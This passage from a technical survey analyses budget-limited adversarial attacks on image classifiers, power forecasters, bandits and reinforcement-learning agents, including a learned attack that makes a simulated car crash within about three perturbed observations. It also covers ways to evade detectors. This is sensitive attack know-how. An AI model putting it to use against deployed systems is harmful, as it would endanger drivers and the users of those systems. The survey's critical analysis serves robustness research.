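A lower query count per image can hide earlier queries to the same victim. MCG, the attack that trains a network to generate perturbations, also fine-tunes its surrogate on what earlier attacks revealed, as Zheng and colleagues describe. Its cost for one image therefore depends on how many images came before. If an attacker spends Q₀ victim queries on preparing the surrogate and q on each of k images, the total is

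Q₀ + k × q

Suppose an attacker wants to alter 20 images, and an older method needs 500 victim queries per image while a newer one needs 50. If the newer method first needs 10,000 victim queries to train a surrogate, it uses 11,000 in total, compared with 10,000 for the older method. The newer method saves queries only if the attacker alters at least 23 images.

With a free, ready-made surrogate, an attacker needs neither these queries nor any training. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP this way in an attack called CTA. CTA needs no class names, because it distorts CLIP's overall description of the image instead of lowering the score of one class. At each step, it averages over ten copies of the image with different random noise. Fan, Chen and colleagues argue that models mostly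 respond similarly to broad patterns and differently to fine ones, and that the noise smooths out the fine ones.

At ε = 16/255, CTA made a ResNet-50 mislabel 68.6% of ImageNet images and a Swin transformer 40.9%. On photographs of house numbers, it made five classifiers mislabel only 17% to 20%, probably because CLIP saw few digits in training. These rates may overstate the attack's success because they count every altered image that the victim mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled anyway. CTA doesn't require the attacker to train anything, but it took 5.0 seconds per image on one graphics card, about ten times as long as the basic iterative attack BIM.

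Surrogate runs can replace many victim queries. UnivIntruder runs 320,000 altered images through CLIP, in 5,000 rounds of 64, and computes a gradient in each round. The attacker does this once for each target class and can then use the resulting perturbation on any number of images. In the Sign Flip test, the perturbation saved about 8,200 victim queries per image, which would have cost about $12 at Google's 2020 price.

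Using a surrogate model in place of some victim queries can also help an attack avoid detection. Lee and colleagues' test for drifting scores needs a sequence of at least 15 similar queries. P-BO needed a median of 11 queries on CIFAR-10, so at least half of its attacks there would have finished before that test could begin.

The attacker's own computation may still be a limit, especially with several surrogates. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the habit of using the same surrogates at every step, and their Selective Ensemble Attack instead picks a few at random at each step. The table shows results for untargeted direct transfer using a standard momentum attack with ε = 16/255 and ten steps per image, averaged over eight victims.

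| Surrogates used | Surrogate gradients per image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 40 | 72.6% |
| 4 chosen at random from 20 at each step | 40 | 88.4% |
| 2 chosen from 20 at each step, without repeats | 20 | 85.5% |
| All 20 at every step | 200 | 93.2% |

With two surrogates per step and no repeats, the attack uses each of the 20 surrogates once. It computes half as many gradients as the attack with a fixed group of four and still beats it, which suggests that variety over the whole attack matters more than variety within a step. However, the attacker must obtain and store all 20 models, and the gain is smaller with stronger transfer methods. Across eight such methods, choosing four surrogates at random instead of using a fixed four raised success by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

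*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) introduces Spiking-PGD, an attack that reduces the computation within each step. Running PGD for 20 to 100 steps takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction, yet the image changes less and less as the attack proceeds. In one ResNet-18, the values in the last layer changed by 38.5% at the first step measured and by 8.1% three steps later. Spiking-PGD recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a set fraction, and otherwise reuses the previous output. Reusing an output would normally cut off the gradient at that layer, so the attack approximates the gradient from one it stored earlier.

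At equal computation, Spiking-PGD lowered the victim's accuracy further than ordinary PGD, with the largest advantage at small budgets. When Hou and colleagues used it to generate training examples for a more robust model, they nearly matched the usual accuracy with less than 30% of the computation, measured in layer operations rather than running time. Each step still makes a forward and a backward pass but skips parts of them, so counting passes would miss this saving. A reused layer still needs some work in the backward pass. Spiking-PGD needs access to a model's internal layers, so it cannot save queries to a remote victim. It could reduce the computation needed to run a surrogate, but the experiments attacked the same model that supplied the gradients, so they don't show how well the resulting images transfer.

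## Choosing which inputs in a stream to perturb

The attacks so far start from an input that the attacker has already decided to alter. At deployment, an attacker who may alter only k of n inputs also has to decide which ones. Let xᵢ be the i-th input, yᵢ its correct label and δᵢ the perturbation that the attacker's chosen method would add to it, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε. The attacker picks a set S of inputs to

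maximise Σ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i in S, with |S| ≤ k

We call each term in the sum the value of its input. The perturbation method is fixed, so the attacker chooses only S.

### Choosing with the whole set in view

An attacker who can see all n inputs and knows the value of perturbing each one can sort them by that value and perturb the top k. This works only if perturbing one input doesn't change the value of perturbing the others, so it fails against an agent whose actions determine what it sees next. Sorting also fails when several inputs feed one prediction. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) considers an attacker who alters a few data series to distort the forecast of another. Finding the best few series exactly is intractable, so the paper uses approximations.

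In practice the attacker has to estimate the values. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) perturbed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked them higher if they fooled more of three surrogate models and took fewer PGD steps to build. They then sent the perturbed images to a victim model trained to resist attacks, in rank order and with one query each. Finding ten that worked took an average of 20.4 queries. An attacker who took the images in random order and ran a full query attack on each needed 24,054.

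Most of that saving came from trying transfer first. Sending the same transferred images in random order took 100.8 queries, so ranking them saved about 80.

Some attackers can't test examples on the victim model before deployment. For this case, *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) proposes building examples on one surrogate model and scoring each by the share of other surrogates it fools. The attacker then deploys the k examples with the highest scores. Random selection had a success rate of about 20%, and this kind of ranking raised it to nearly the highest rate possible with those examples.

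*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) is much more pessimistic, concluding that an attacker can't predict whether a particular example will transfer. It compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one victim, the surrogates agreed on 14% in targeted attacks and 27% in untargeted ones. This conclusion may still be compatible with the more optimistic result above, because an attacker choosing the best 20 of 10,000 examples needs the ranking to be right only near the top.

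### Choosing as inputs arrive

In a live stream, the attacker must decide on each input before seeing the next and can't go back. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that this is the k-secretary problem, in which an employer interviews n candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the k hires with the greatest total value. The employer risks filling places too early and missing better candidates, or waiting too long and losing good ones.

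Their algorithm, VIRTUAL+, has two phases:

1. Observing: attack none of the first t inputs, but work out their values and keep the k largest in a reference list.
2. Selecting: compare each later input with the smallest value on the list. If the new value is at least as large, attack the input and put its value on the list in place of the smallest. Stop after k attacks.

The invented stream below has ten inputs, of which the attacker may alter two. The attacker observes the first four.

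| Input | Value | Reference list on arrival | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1.2, 3.1, 0.4, 2.6 | being built | observe |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.1, 2.6 | pass |
| 6 | 3.8 | 3.1, 2.6 | attack |
| 7 | 2.9 | 3.8, 3.1 | pass |
| 8 | 4.7 | 3.8, 3.1 | attack |
| 9 | 4.1 | 4.7, 3.8 | no attacks left |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.7, 3.8 | no attacks left |

The attacker gets a total of 8.5, out of a best possible 4.7 + 4.1 = 8.8. Input 7 shows why the list changes during the selecting phase. *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (2026) describes another algorithm, SINGLE-REF, which keeps one threshold from the observing phase and accepts the first k later items that exceed it. With a threshold of 2.6, it would have attacked inputs 6 and 7 for a total of 6.7.

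VIRTUAL+ can also fail to attack any input. This happens in 2 of every 15 random orders, when the values 4.7 and 4.1 both arrive among the first four and no later input can join the list. The attacker could use leftover attacks on the last few inputs, but the rule above does not include this.

### How close the algorithm comes to the best choice

The competitive ratio compares an algorithm's average total, over all arrival orders, with the best total possible in hindsight. A ratio of 0.4 means that, for large n, the algorithm averages at least 40% of the best total, whatever the values are. For VIRTUAL+, the ratio equals the average probability of selecting an input that belongs to the true top k.

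To compute this probability for k = 2, let α = t/n be the share of the stream that the attacker observes first, and suppose one of the two best inputs arrives after a share x of the stream has passed. If x is below α, the attacker is still observing and misses the input. Otherwise, the input's value is high enough to join the list, so the attacker attacks it unless it has already used both attacks.

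The attacker has used no attacks if the two largest earlier values both arrived in the observing phase, which has probability (α/x)². The probability of having used exactly one is 2(α/x)² ln(x/α). Adding the two and averaging over all arrival times gives

∫ from α to 1 of (α/x)² [1 + 2 ln(x/α)] dx = 3α − 3α² + 2α² ln α

The slope of this expression is 3 − 4α + 4α ln α, which reaches zero at α ≈ 0.382, where the competitive ratio is about 0.427. The exact length of the observing phase matters little, since the ratio is still 0.413 at α = 0.3 and 0.403 at α = 0.5. For a stream of ten inputs, observing the first four is best, and the attacker then selects each of the top two with probability 0.475.

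The ratio rises to 0.457 for k = 3 and 0.477 for k = 4. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that VIRTUAL+ has the best known ratio among algorithms with a single observing phase when k is below 5. SINGLE-REF does better from k = 5 to k = 100. More complex algorithms can do better still, but the attacker has to recalculate their many thresholds for each stream length.

Recorded traffic would help the attacker too. *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* (2019) studies how well someone can choose a single item after seeing a sample of similar ones. With no sample, the guaranteed ratio is 1/e, or about 0.37. It rises to about 0.55 with a sample half as long as the stream and to 0.63 with one as long as the stream.

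All these guarantees assume that inputs arrive in random order, which isn't true of frames from a car's camera, because each resembles the one before. If the values fall steadily, VIRTUAL+ never attacks, and if they rise steadily, it uses all its attacks as soon as the observing phase ends. The attacker also needs to know n, at least roughly, to decide when to stop observing.

### Experiments on images

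Mladenovic and colleagues tested the algorithms without querying the victim model. They drew a surrogate and a victim at random from a collection of trained models, used the surrogate to compute a perturbation for each arriving image, and took the surrogate's loss as the image's value. They compared PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a weaker attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient.

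The table gives the share of selected images that fooled ordinary victims when k was 1,000. The MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 streams each had 10,000 images.

| Dataset | Attack | Random selection | VIRTUAL+ | Whole set in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
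| ImageNet | FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

PGD was the stronger attack on randomly selected images, but FGSM was stronger on all three datasets when VIRTUAL+ selected the images. PGD raises the surrogate's loss so effectively that many images with high surrogate loss still fail to fool the victim model. A high loss after one FGSM step is a better sign that an image is also easy to attack on other models. On MNIST, selecting PGD images by surrogate loss did worse than selecting them at random, although the random results varied widely between runs.

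VIRTUAL+ came within about 1.3 percentage points of the method that had access to the whole set, so deciding on the spot put the attacker at very little disadvantage here. That comparison probably leaves out the effect of relying on a surrogate, because the whole-set method seems to have relied on one too. Mladenovic and colleagues describe that method as using the victim's true losses, but against an MNIST model trained to resist attacks, only eight of the ten images it chose fooled the victim. About 210 of the 10,000 images would have fooled it, so a ranking by the victim's own losses should have found ten.

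Selection also makes robust models look much weaker. Against this robust MNIST model, FGSM fooled the victim on 2.1% of randomly selected images but on 68.2% of the ten that VIRTUAL+ selected. At k = 1,000 the rate dropped to 12.7%, partly because only about 210 images were vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 at k = 1,000, FGSM with VIRTUAL+ succeeded more often against a robust victim (91.7%) than against ordinary ones (85.2%). Fewer attacks succeed against the robust model overall, but the surrogate's loss separates successful attacks from failed ones more clearly.

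Choosing inputs this way lowers the attacker's risk of detection but doesn't save much computation. To learn each input's value, the attacker has to build a perturbation for it, and must do this for every input until the last attack, including those in the observing phase.

### When a surrogate only estimates the values

The competitive ratio of 0.427 assumes that the attacker knows each input's true value. With a surrogate, the attacker sees only an estimate. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that an input in the true top k has a probability of at least γ of also being in the top k by estimated value. If C is the ratio with known values and Cₛ the ratio with estimates, they prove that

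γC ≤ Cₛ ≤ C

If γ is 0.5 and k is 2, the guarantee falls from 0.427 to about 0.21. The proof also assumes that estimation errors are independent, which is doubtful for a surrogate that makes similar errors on similar images.

The competitive ratio is a poor predictor of the attack success rate, because any image that the victim mislabels counts as a success, even if it isn't one of the k most damaging. In the two MNIST settings tested at k = 1,000, only 324 and 230 of the true top 1,000 inputs were also in the surrogate's top 1,000. That would cut the guarantee to about a third or a quarter of C, yet the attacks worked far better than this suggests. With FGSM on CIFAR-10 and k = 10, VIRTUAL+ found only 4.3% of the true top ten on average, but 82.9% of the images it chose fooled the victim.

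### INTARG: attacking a power forecast

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attack a model that forecasts electricity use one step ahead. The attacker knows the model's parameters but can keep only recent data. Alongside each forecast, a second component gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a set probability. INTARG uses the width of this interval to decide when to attack:

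1. Compute the width Wₜ, the upper end of the interval minus the lower end.
2. Choose a target attack rate ρ, such as 10%, and set the threshold Tₜ to the (1 − ρ)-quantile of recent widths. For ρ = 10%, one tenth of recent widths lie above it.
3. Perturb the input at step t if Wₜ ≥ Tₜ, and otherwise leave it alone.

INTARG attacks when the interval is unusually wide. A wide interval normally indicates low confidence, because the model needs a larger range to be likely to include the true value. The paper says instead that wide intervals indicate high confidence and that the method targets the moments when the model is most confident. Yet it also says, in explaining how it builds the intervals, that they widen in noisy periods. If the experiments followed the stated rule, INTARG attacked when the forecasts were least certain.

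The rule has no hard limit on k. If the intervals keep getting wider, each new width tends to exceed the recent ones, and the attack rate can rise well above ρ. *Learning to Attack* (2026), which targets a system that chooses between options and learns from the results, does set a fixed total number of attacks. Its method scores each input on likely success, impact and stealth. As the number of attacks left per remaining step falls, the score gives more weight to stealth and less to impact.

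The INTARG experiments used about two million minute-by-minute readings from one household and about 500,000 from each of 25 homes in Texas. INTARG attacked fewer than 10% of steps. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compared the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error, under INTARG and under an attack that ignored the intervals. The error under INTARG was up to 2.17 times as large on the household data and up to 2.42 times as large on the Texas data, but 1.08 times as large in the weakest case.

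The figure of 2.42 compares INTARG's error with another attack's, not with the forecaster's normal error. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues calculated INTARG's error only on the steps it attacked, and they don't report the error on those steps without an attack. If wide intervals mark volatile periods, the forecasts there would have been poor anyway. Suppose the normal error is 0.20 in volatile periods and 0.07 on average, and any attack adds 0.03. INTARG's error would be 0.23 and the other attack's 0.10, a ratio of 2.3, even though both attacks added the same amount. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from choosing steps that were already hard to forecast.

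INTARG also appeared harder to detect. With FGSM at ε = 0.05 on the household data, a detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say the detector still caught a large share of the attacks but raised many false alarms, so the low score doesn't mean the attacks went unnoticed.

Perturbing fewer steps can make an attack easier to catch. In another energy-forecasting test, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) compared an attack on every time step with one on 40% of them. The sparse attack needed larger changes at each perturbed step to do similar damage, and the detector missed slightly fewer sparse attacks than full ones.

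### A limit on the average perturbation

A defender who wants a guarantee has to state what the attacker may do across the whole stream. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, limit the average size of the perturbations instead of the number of altered inputs:

(1/n) Σ ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε̄

The sum covers all n inputs, and δᵢ is zero for any input the attacker doesn't change. If the average limit is 0.01 and the stream has 10,000 inputs, the attacker may change every input by 0.01, 20 inputs by 5 each, or one input by 100. An attacker who can change at most k inputs, each by at most ε, stays within an average of kε/n. But an attacker limited only by that average can change more than k inputs, or even all of them.

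Kumar and colleagues study models that base each prediction on the latest w inputs, called a sliding window. Their defence adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each input once. They prove that an attacker can lower the model's average performance, measured from 0 to 1, by at most

w · erf(ε̄ / (2√2 σ))

compared with the same noisy model without an attack. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The bound contains w because each input appears in at most w windows, so altering it can affect at most w predictions. It does not depend on n, which makes it usable for very long streams.

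With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε̄ = 0.1, average accuracy can fall by at most about 20 percentage points. With w = 10, the bound is 99 points, which guarantees almost nothing. In tests on spoken digits and on motion-sensor recordings of human activity, smaller windows also gave stronger guarantees.

The guarantee holds however the attacker divides the total perturbation among inputs, even if the attacker knows the model fully and perturbs the same input differently in each window. To test the guarantee, Kumar and colleagues built an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error at each step. The attack makes that change if the average perturbation so far stays within the limit, and otherwise leaves the input unchanged so that it can perturb later inputs more. Unlike VIRTUAL+, it doesn't wait for more valuable inputs, because every wrong prediction counts the same.

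A hard limit on k, the number of inputs the attacker can alter, gives a simpler guarantee. If each altered input affects at most w predictions, at most w × k of the n predictions can change, however large the perturbations are. For k = 20, n = 10,000 and w = 2, that is 40 predictions, or 0.4% of the stream. This guarantee requires no added noise, but the defender must have some way to enforce the 20-input limit.

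## Choosing when to perturb an agent's observations

Choosing which inputs to perturb by valuing each one separately, as in the previous section, doesn't work against a system whose actions determine what it sees next, such as a self-driving policy.

### How one altered observation affects later steps

Reinforcement learning trains such a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of the true state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a drive or a game. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

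r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The attacker changes what the agent sees but not the true state. The next state then depends on the true current state and on the action the agent took after seeing the false one (*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a perturbation directly affects only one decision. The consequences can last much longer, since a car that brakes late at one step is in a different place at every later step. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the agent's path, unlike those in ordinary classification.

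Ranking steps by the effect of perturbing each one alone can fail because the effects interact. If one false observation makes a car enter a junction too fast and a second stops it from braking, the two together may cause a crash even though each would be harmless alone. In another drive, either one might be enough to cause a crash, and altering both would gain nothing more. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since a 30-step episode has more than a billion possible sets of steps to attack, and 4,526 even if the attacker may alter at most three.

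### Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put the problem in the form that later work adopted. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses a switch bₜ and a perturbation δₜ for each step to

minimise the agent's expected total reward, where the agent sees sₜ + bₜδₜ, each bₜ is 0 or 1, and Σ bₜ ≤ Γ

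Here L corresponds to n and Γ to k. This is a mixed-integer problem, meaning that some variables are whole numbers and others vary continuously. Such problems are hard to solve, and this one is harder because each observation depends on everything before it. Lin and colleagues therefore used a simple rule. Let π(sₜ, a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a. The attacker computes

c(sₜ) = maxₐ π(sₜ, a) − minₐ π(sₜ, a)

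and attacks if c(sₜ) is at least a threshold β.

In the video game Pong, an agent whose paddle must move up at once might give probabilities of 0.90 to "up", 0.08 to "stay" and 0.02 to "down", so c is 0.88. When the ball is far away, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so c is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would act only at the first moment, using a perturbation that makes the agent choose its least preferred action. In the paper's own example, a perturbation at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while one at step 25 had no effect on the reward.

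Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games, with agents trained by two standard methods, A3C and DQN. They varied β and recorded the reward at each attack rate. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them, with each pixel value changed by less than about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The rule doesn't enforce the limit Γ, because β controls the number of attacks only indirectly. The 25% figure is the lowest attack rate on the measured curves that matched the full attack, so an attacker would not know the right threshold in advance. The rule also ignores what happens after the current step, and an agent may strongly prefer one action even when another would earn almost as much reward. The attacker also needs the agent's action probabilities at every step, including the three quarters it doesn't attack.

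### Predicting the damage before attacking

A second method from Lin and colleagues, the enchanting attack, does look ahead and tries to steer the agent into a chosen state several steps later. A neural network predicts the video frames that would follow from different sequences of actions, and a search over 2,000 sampled sequences finds those that end closest to the target. The attacker alters the current observation to induce the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. With targets up to 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. In the other two, enemies that moved at random made the predictions less accurate. The attack alters the observation at every step, so it does not reduce the number of perturbed inputs.

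*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses prediction to decide when to attack. Its critical point attack works as follows:

1. Predict where the agent would be M steps from now without interference.
2. List every sequence of actions that the attacker could induce over the next N steps, and predict the state after M steps for each.
3. Measure how far each outcome departs from the undisturbed one. In a racing simulator, the measure is the car's distance from the centre of the road.
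4. Attack if the largest departure exceeds a threshold. Otherwise move on one step and repeat.

The attack needed one altered observation in the racing simulator and two in Pong and Breakout, while an earlier method that attacked at fixed intervals needed about 120 per episode. Altering fewer observations requires more runs of the agent's policy. With six possible actions and N = 2, the attacker must compare 36 sequences and, for each one, run the policy on predicted states for the remaining M − 2 steps. Someone also has to define damage for each new task, because predicted rewards became inaccurate over longer periods.

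*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to teams of agents. It favours starting when the first attack and the follow-up attacks over the next few steps are predicted to cause a large total loss of future reward.

Choosing when to attack doesn't always reduce the number of attacks needed. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an attacker to decide when to jam a controller's signals, which blocks information instead of altering it. On two of three simulated tasks, the learned attacker always started at the first opportunity. It needed 34 and 35 time steps of jamming to crash 95% of episodes, compared with 30 for an attacker that jammed from the start. On the third task, a small drone, the learned attacker needed 31 steps and the simple one needed more than 80. Fixed schedules are therefore a useful comparison, and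 *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, includes attacks on every n-th frame.

### Learning when to attack a driving policy

The thresholds above need tuning for each task. In the driving-policy attack described at the start of this report, Fan and colleagues instead train a second agent to choose when to attack and which action to induce. They keep the mixed-integer problem of Lin and colleagues but change its objective. The driving policy earns reward for speed and loses reward for a collision, so an attacker who minimised that reward might just slow the car down. Their attacker therefore gets a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and maximises the expected discounted total.

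At each step, the attack does the following:

1. The attacking policy receives the current observation, the number of attacks left and the action the victim would take without interference.
2. It outputs a switch value between −1 and 1, and a "lure action", the acceleration or braking it should induce.
3. If the switch value is at least 0 and attacks remain, FGSM or PGD alters the observation within ε to make the victim choose the lure action. Otherwise the observation stays as it is.
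4. The victim acts on the observation it receives, and the simulator reports whether the car has crashed.

Fan and colleagues end each training episode as soon as the attacker has used its last attack, a method they call trajectory clipping. Without it, much of the training data would come from steps at which the attacker could no longer attack. Clipping also means that a crash one step after the last attack earns no reward, so training favours policies that keep an attack in reserve.

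The simulated car turns left across traffic at a junction without signals. The policy controls only acceleration and braking, and its observation describes the car's own motion and the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. Fan and colleagues attacked policies trained by three general methods (PPO, SAC and TD3) and by FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving.

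They compared their attack with three others. At every step, the random attack tries to induce a random action and the unlimited attack tries to induce a learned one. The forced-action attack replaces the victim's action directly, which shows what would happen if every perturbation worked. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of attacked steps over 100 episodes. All attacks that alter observations use FGSM.

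| Victim | No attack | Random | Unlimited | Fan and colleagues | Forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46%, 25.8 | 98%, 17.4 | 96%, 2.5 | 100%, 1.6 |
| SAC | 0% | 47%, 24.6 | 94%, 20.1 | 88%, 2.7 | 100%, 3.9 |
| TD3 | 20% | 76%, 22.2 | 100%, 17.4 | 94%, 2.0 | 94%, 1.9 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49%, 23.9 | 100%, 16.7 | 94%, 2.8 | 94%, 2.8 |

With PGD, the limited attack caused collisions in 89% to 98% of episodes and altered 2.1 to 3.4 steps on average. With two qualifications, these results support the paper's summary that the attack causes collisions in over 90% of episodes within three attacks "in most cases".

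In ordinary and heavy traffic, 11 of the 16 combinations of victim and perturbation method had rates above 90%. In light traffic, the rates ranged from 64% to 84%. The forced-action attack also reached only 70% to 84% there, so the scarcity of cars to hit probably mattered more than any weakness in the perturbations.

Three is also the average number of attacks, not the limit Γ. Fan and colleagues trained attackers with limits from 5 to 10 against FNI-RL. Collision rates ranged from 86% to 94%, while the average number of attacks stayed between 2.6 and 3.6. Some episodes needed more than the average because a perturbation failed and the attacker had to try again. When the test allowed only three or four attacks, the collision rate exceeded 70% in most cases. An attacker with a hard limit of three should therefore expect a lower collision rate than the headline figure.

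The experiments don't isolate the benefit of good timing. The random and unlimited attacks try to alter every step, and the forced-action attack learns its own timing. None of them induces well-chosen actions at about three randomly chosen steps, so the choice of action may explain part of the success.

To compare attacks by a single number, Fan and colleagues define attack efficiency as

AE = C · e^(−0.05A)

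where C is the collision rate and A is the average number of attacked steps. Each additional attacked step lowers the score by about 5%. Against the PPO policy, the limited attack scores 0.96 × e^(−0.05 × 2.51) = 0.85 and the unlimited attack 0.98 × e^(−0.05 × 17.42) = 0.41, so the score is about twice as high.

The size of this advantage depends heavily on the weight of 0.05, which Fan and colleagues chose. With a weight of 0.01, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.82, an improvement of 14% instead of 107%. The paper also reports an average improvement of 160% over the unlimited attack in ordinary traffic, but its published scores give an average of about 120% and a minimum of 85%. The measure also doesn't account for the number of queries an attack uses.

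### The queries behind three attacked steps

The published algorithm uses 24,000 victim queries to train the attacking policy. It runs the victim twice at each of the 12,000 training steps, once on the true observation to get the victim's original action and once on the observation that the attacker passes on. Reusing the first answer when the attacker leaves an observation unchanged might reduce the total somewhat, but training would still need at least 12,000 queries.

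These queries are in addition to the gradient computations for FGSM or PGD. Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box and say the attacker has no access to the victim's gradients, but FGSM and PGD need gradients from some model, and the paper doesn't describe a surrogate. A follow-up paper, *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), lists the victim's policy itself among the inputs to the perturbation method, which suggests white-box access, at least for this part of the attack.

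Training also involves perturbing far more than three observations. With at most 30 steps per episode, 12,000 steps make at least 400 episodes, and the limit on attacks applies to each episode separately. The extra attacks and crashes do little harm in a simulator, but an attacker who had to learn on a real car would probably be noticed long before training ended.

Even after training, the attacking policy needs the action the victim would take on the true observation before it can choose whether to interfere. A full drive could therefore require 30 queries to the victim for three attacks. An attacker between the sensors and the controller can't query the controller without also making the car act, so in practice the attack needs a copy of the driving policy or a good surrogate.

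Fan, Lei and Chang found that a tight limit on attacked steps restricts what the attacking policy can try, which can make learning unstable and often leads to failure in complex settings. To address this, they collect successful attacks from earlier attackers, train an "expert" policy to imitate them, and penalise the new attacker for departing from the expert. The penalty weakens as the new attacker improves, because the expert may be wrong in unfamiliar traffic. Training the earlier attackers also used victim queries, which should be included in the total unless those attackers already existed for another purpose.

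### Fewer queries with every frame perturbed

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the opposite priority. They attack agents that act on camera images and try to reduce interaction with the victim and its environment while training the attack. A generator network G produces a perturbation, clip(G(s), −ε, ε) with ε = 8/255, for every image s, and there is no limit on the number of altered frames.

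Training uses two other networks besides the generator and a discriminator that keeps the altered frames looking natural. A "shadow" critic estimates the victim's future reward after a perturbation, and its gradients are used to train the generator to lower that reward. A world model predicts the next image and reward, so part of the training can use predicted frames. The attack is stronger when the critic learns from perturbed episodes. When Huang and colleagues trained it on clean images instead, the victim's reward on a simulated walking task was 118, compared with 36 under the full attack and 944 with no attack.

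On five simulated robot tasks, SEBA used 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 victim queries for training. Two rival methods that also train an attacking policy used about 4 million of each. These seem to be fixed training budgets, so they don't show how many queries each method needs to reach a given result. SEBA still did more damage. On a running task, it cut the victim's reward from 859 to 1.6, while the rivals cut it to 147 and 272.

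The world model doesn't reduce the number of victim queries. Training with it took 160,000 real steps, each accompanied by four imagined ones, and the victim had to choose an action for every frame, which gives 160,000 × 5 = 800,000 queries. Training without it took 800,000 environment steps and the same number of queries. Huang and colleagues attribute SEBA's advantage over its rivals to the critic's gradients, because the rivals have to explore changes to about 21,000 pixel values by trial and error.

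Training SEBA takes 800,000 queries to the victim, but the trained attack needs no more to build its perturbations. *Square Attack* used 202 queries per frame in the same tests, so SEBA saves queries only if the attacker can alter more than about 4,000 frames. If the attacker could alter only 20 frames, *Square Attack* would need about 4,040 queries. When both attacks altered every frame, however, SEBA did far more damage on most of the tasks.

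*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reduces queries further. Its attacker learns from recordings of safe behaviour, which need not come from the victim, and makes no victim queries beyond the robot's normal operation. But the attacker uses its own surrogate policy to search for a new perturbation at every control step, so it too reduces queries without limiting how many observations it alters.

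### Rationing attacks on a system that keeps learning

Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, attack a system that is still learning, whereas the earlier victims had finished training. The system, a contextual bandit, receives descriptions of several options in each round, picks one and learns from its reward. In one test, the options were ten restaurants, one with a reward of 1 and the others with a reward of 0. The bandit's choice doesn't affect which options it receives next, but an altered description can make it learn something false and so change its later choices.

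The attack, AdvBandit, may alter at most B of T rounds, normally 200 of 5,000. (The paper's problem statement defines B as a limit on the total size of the perturbations, but its algorithm subtracts one for each attacked round.) It has four parts:

1. Watch the victim's choices for 400 rounds and train a surrogate to reproduce them, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain someone's choices. Retrain it every 100 rounds, because the victim keeps changing.
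2. Score each new round from 0 to 1 on the chance of success, the reward the victim would lose, and how normal the input would look to a defence.
3. Combine the three scores and attack if the result is high enough.
4. Use PGD on the surrogate to push the victim towards the option with the lowest estimated reward, while keeping the change hard to detect. A Gaussian process, as in P-BO, learns how to weigh damage against two kinds of concealment.

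The threshold in the third part depends on how many attacks are left. If b attacks and T − t rounds remain, the attacker interferes only when the score is in the top b/(T − t) of past scores. With 160 attacks left after 1,000 of 5,000 rounds, that is the top 160/4,000, or 4%. After 3,000 rounds, it is the top 8% if all 160 attacks remain and the top 2% if only 40 do. Attacks stop when b reaches zero, so this rule enforces a hard limit, unlike INTARG's threshold on interval widths.

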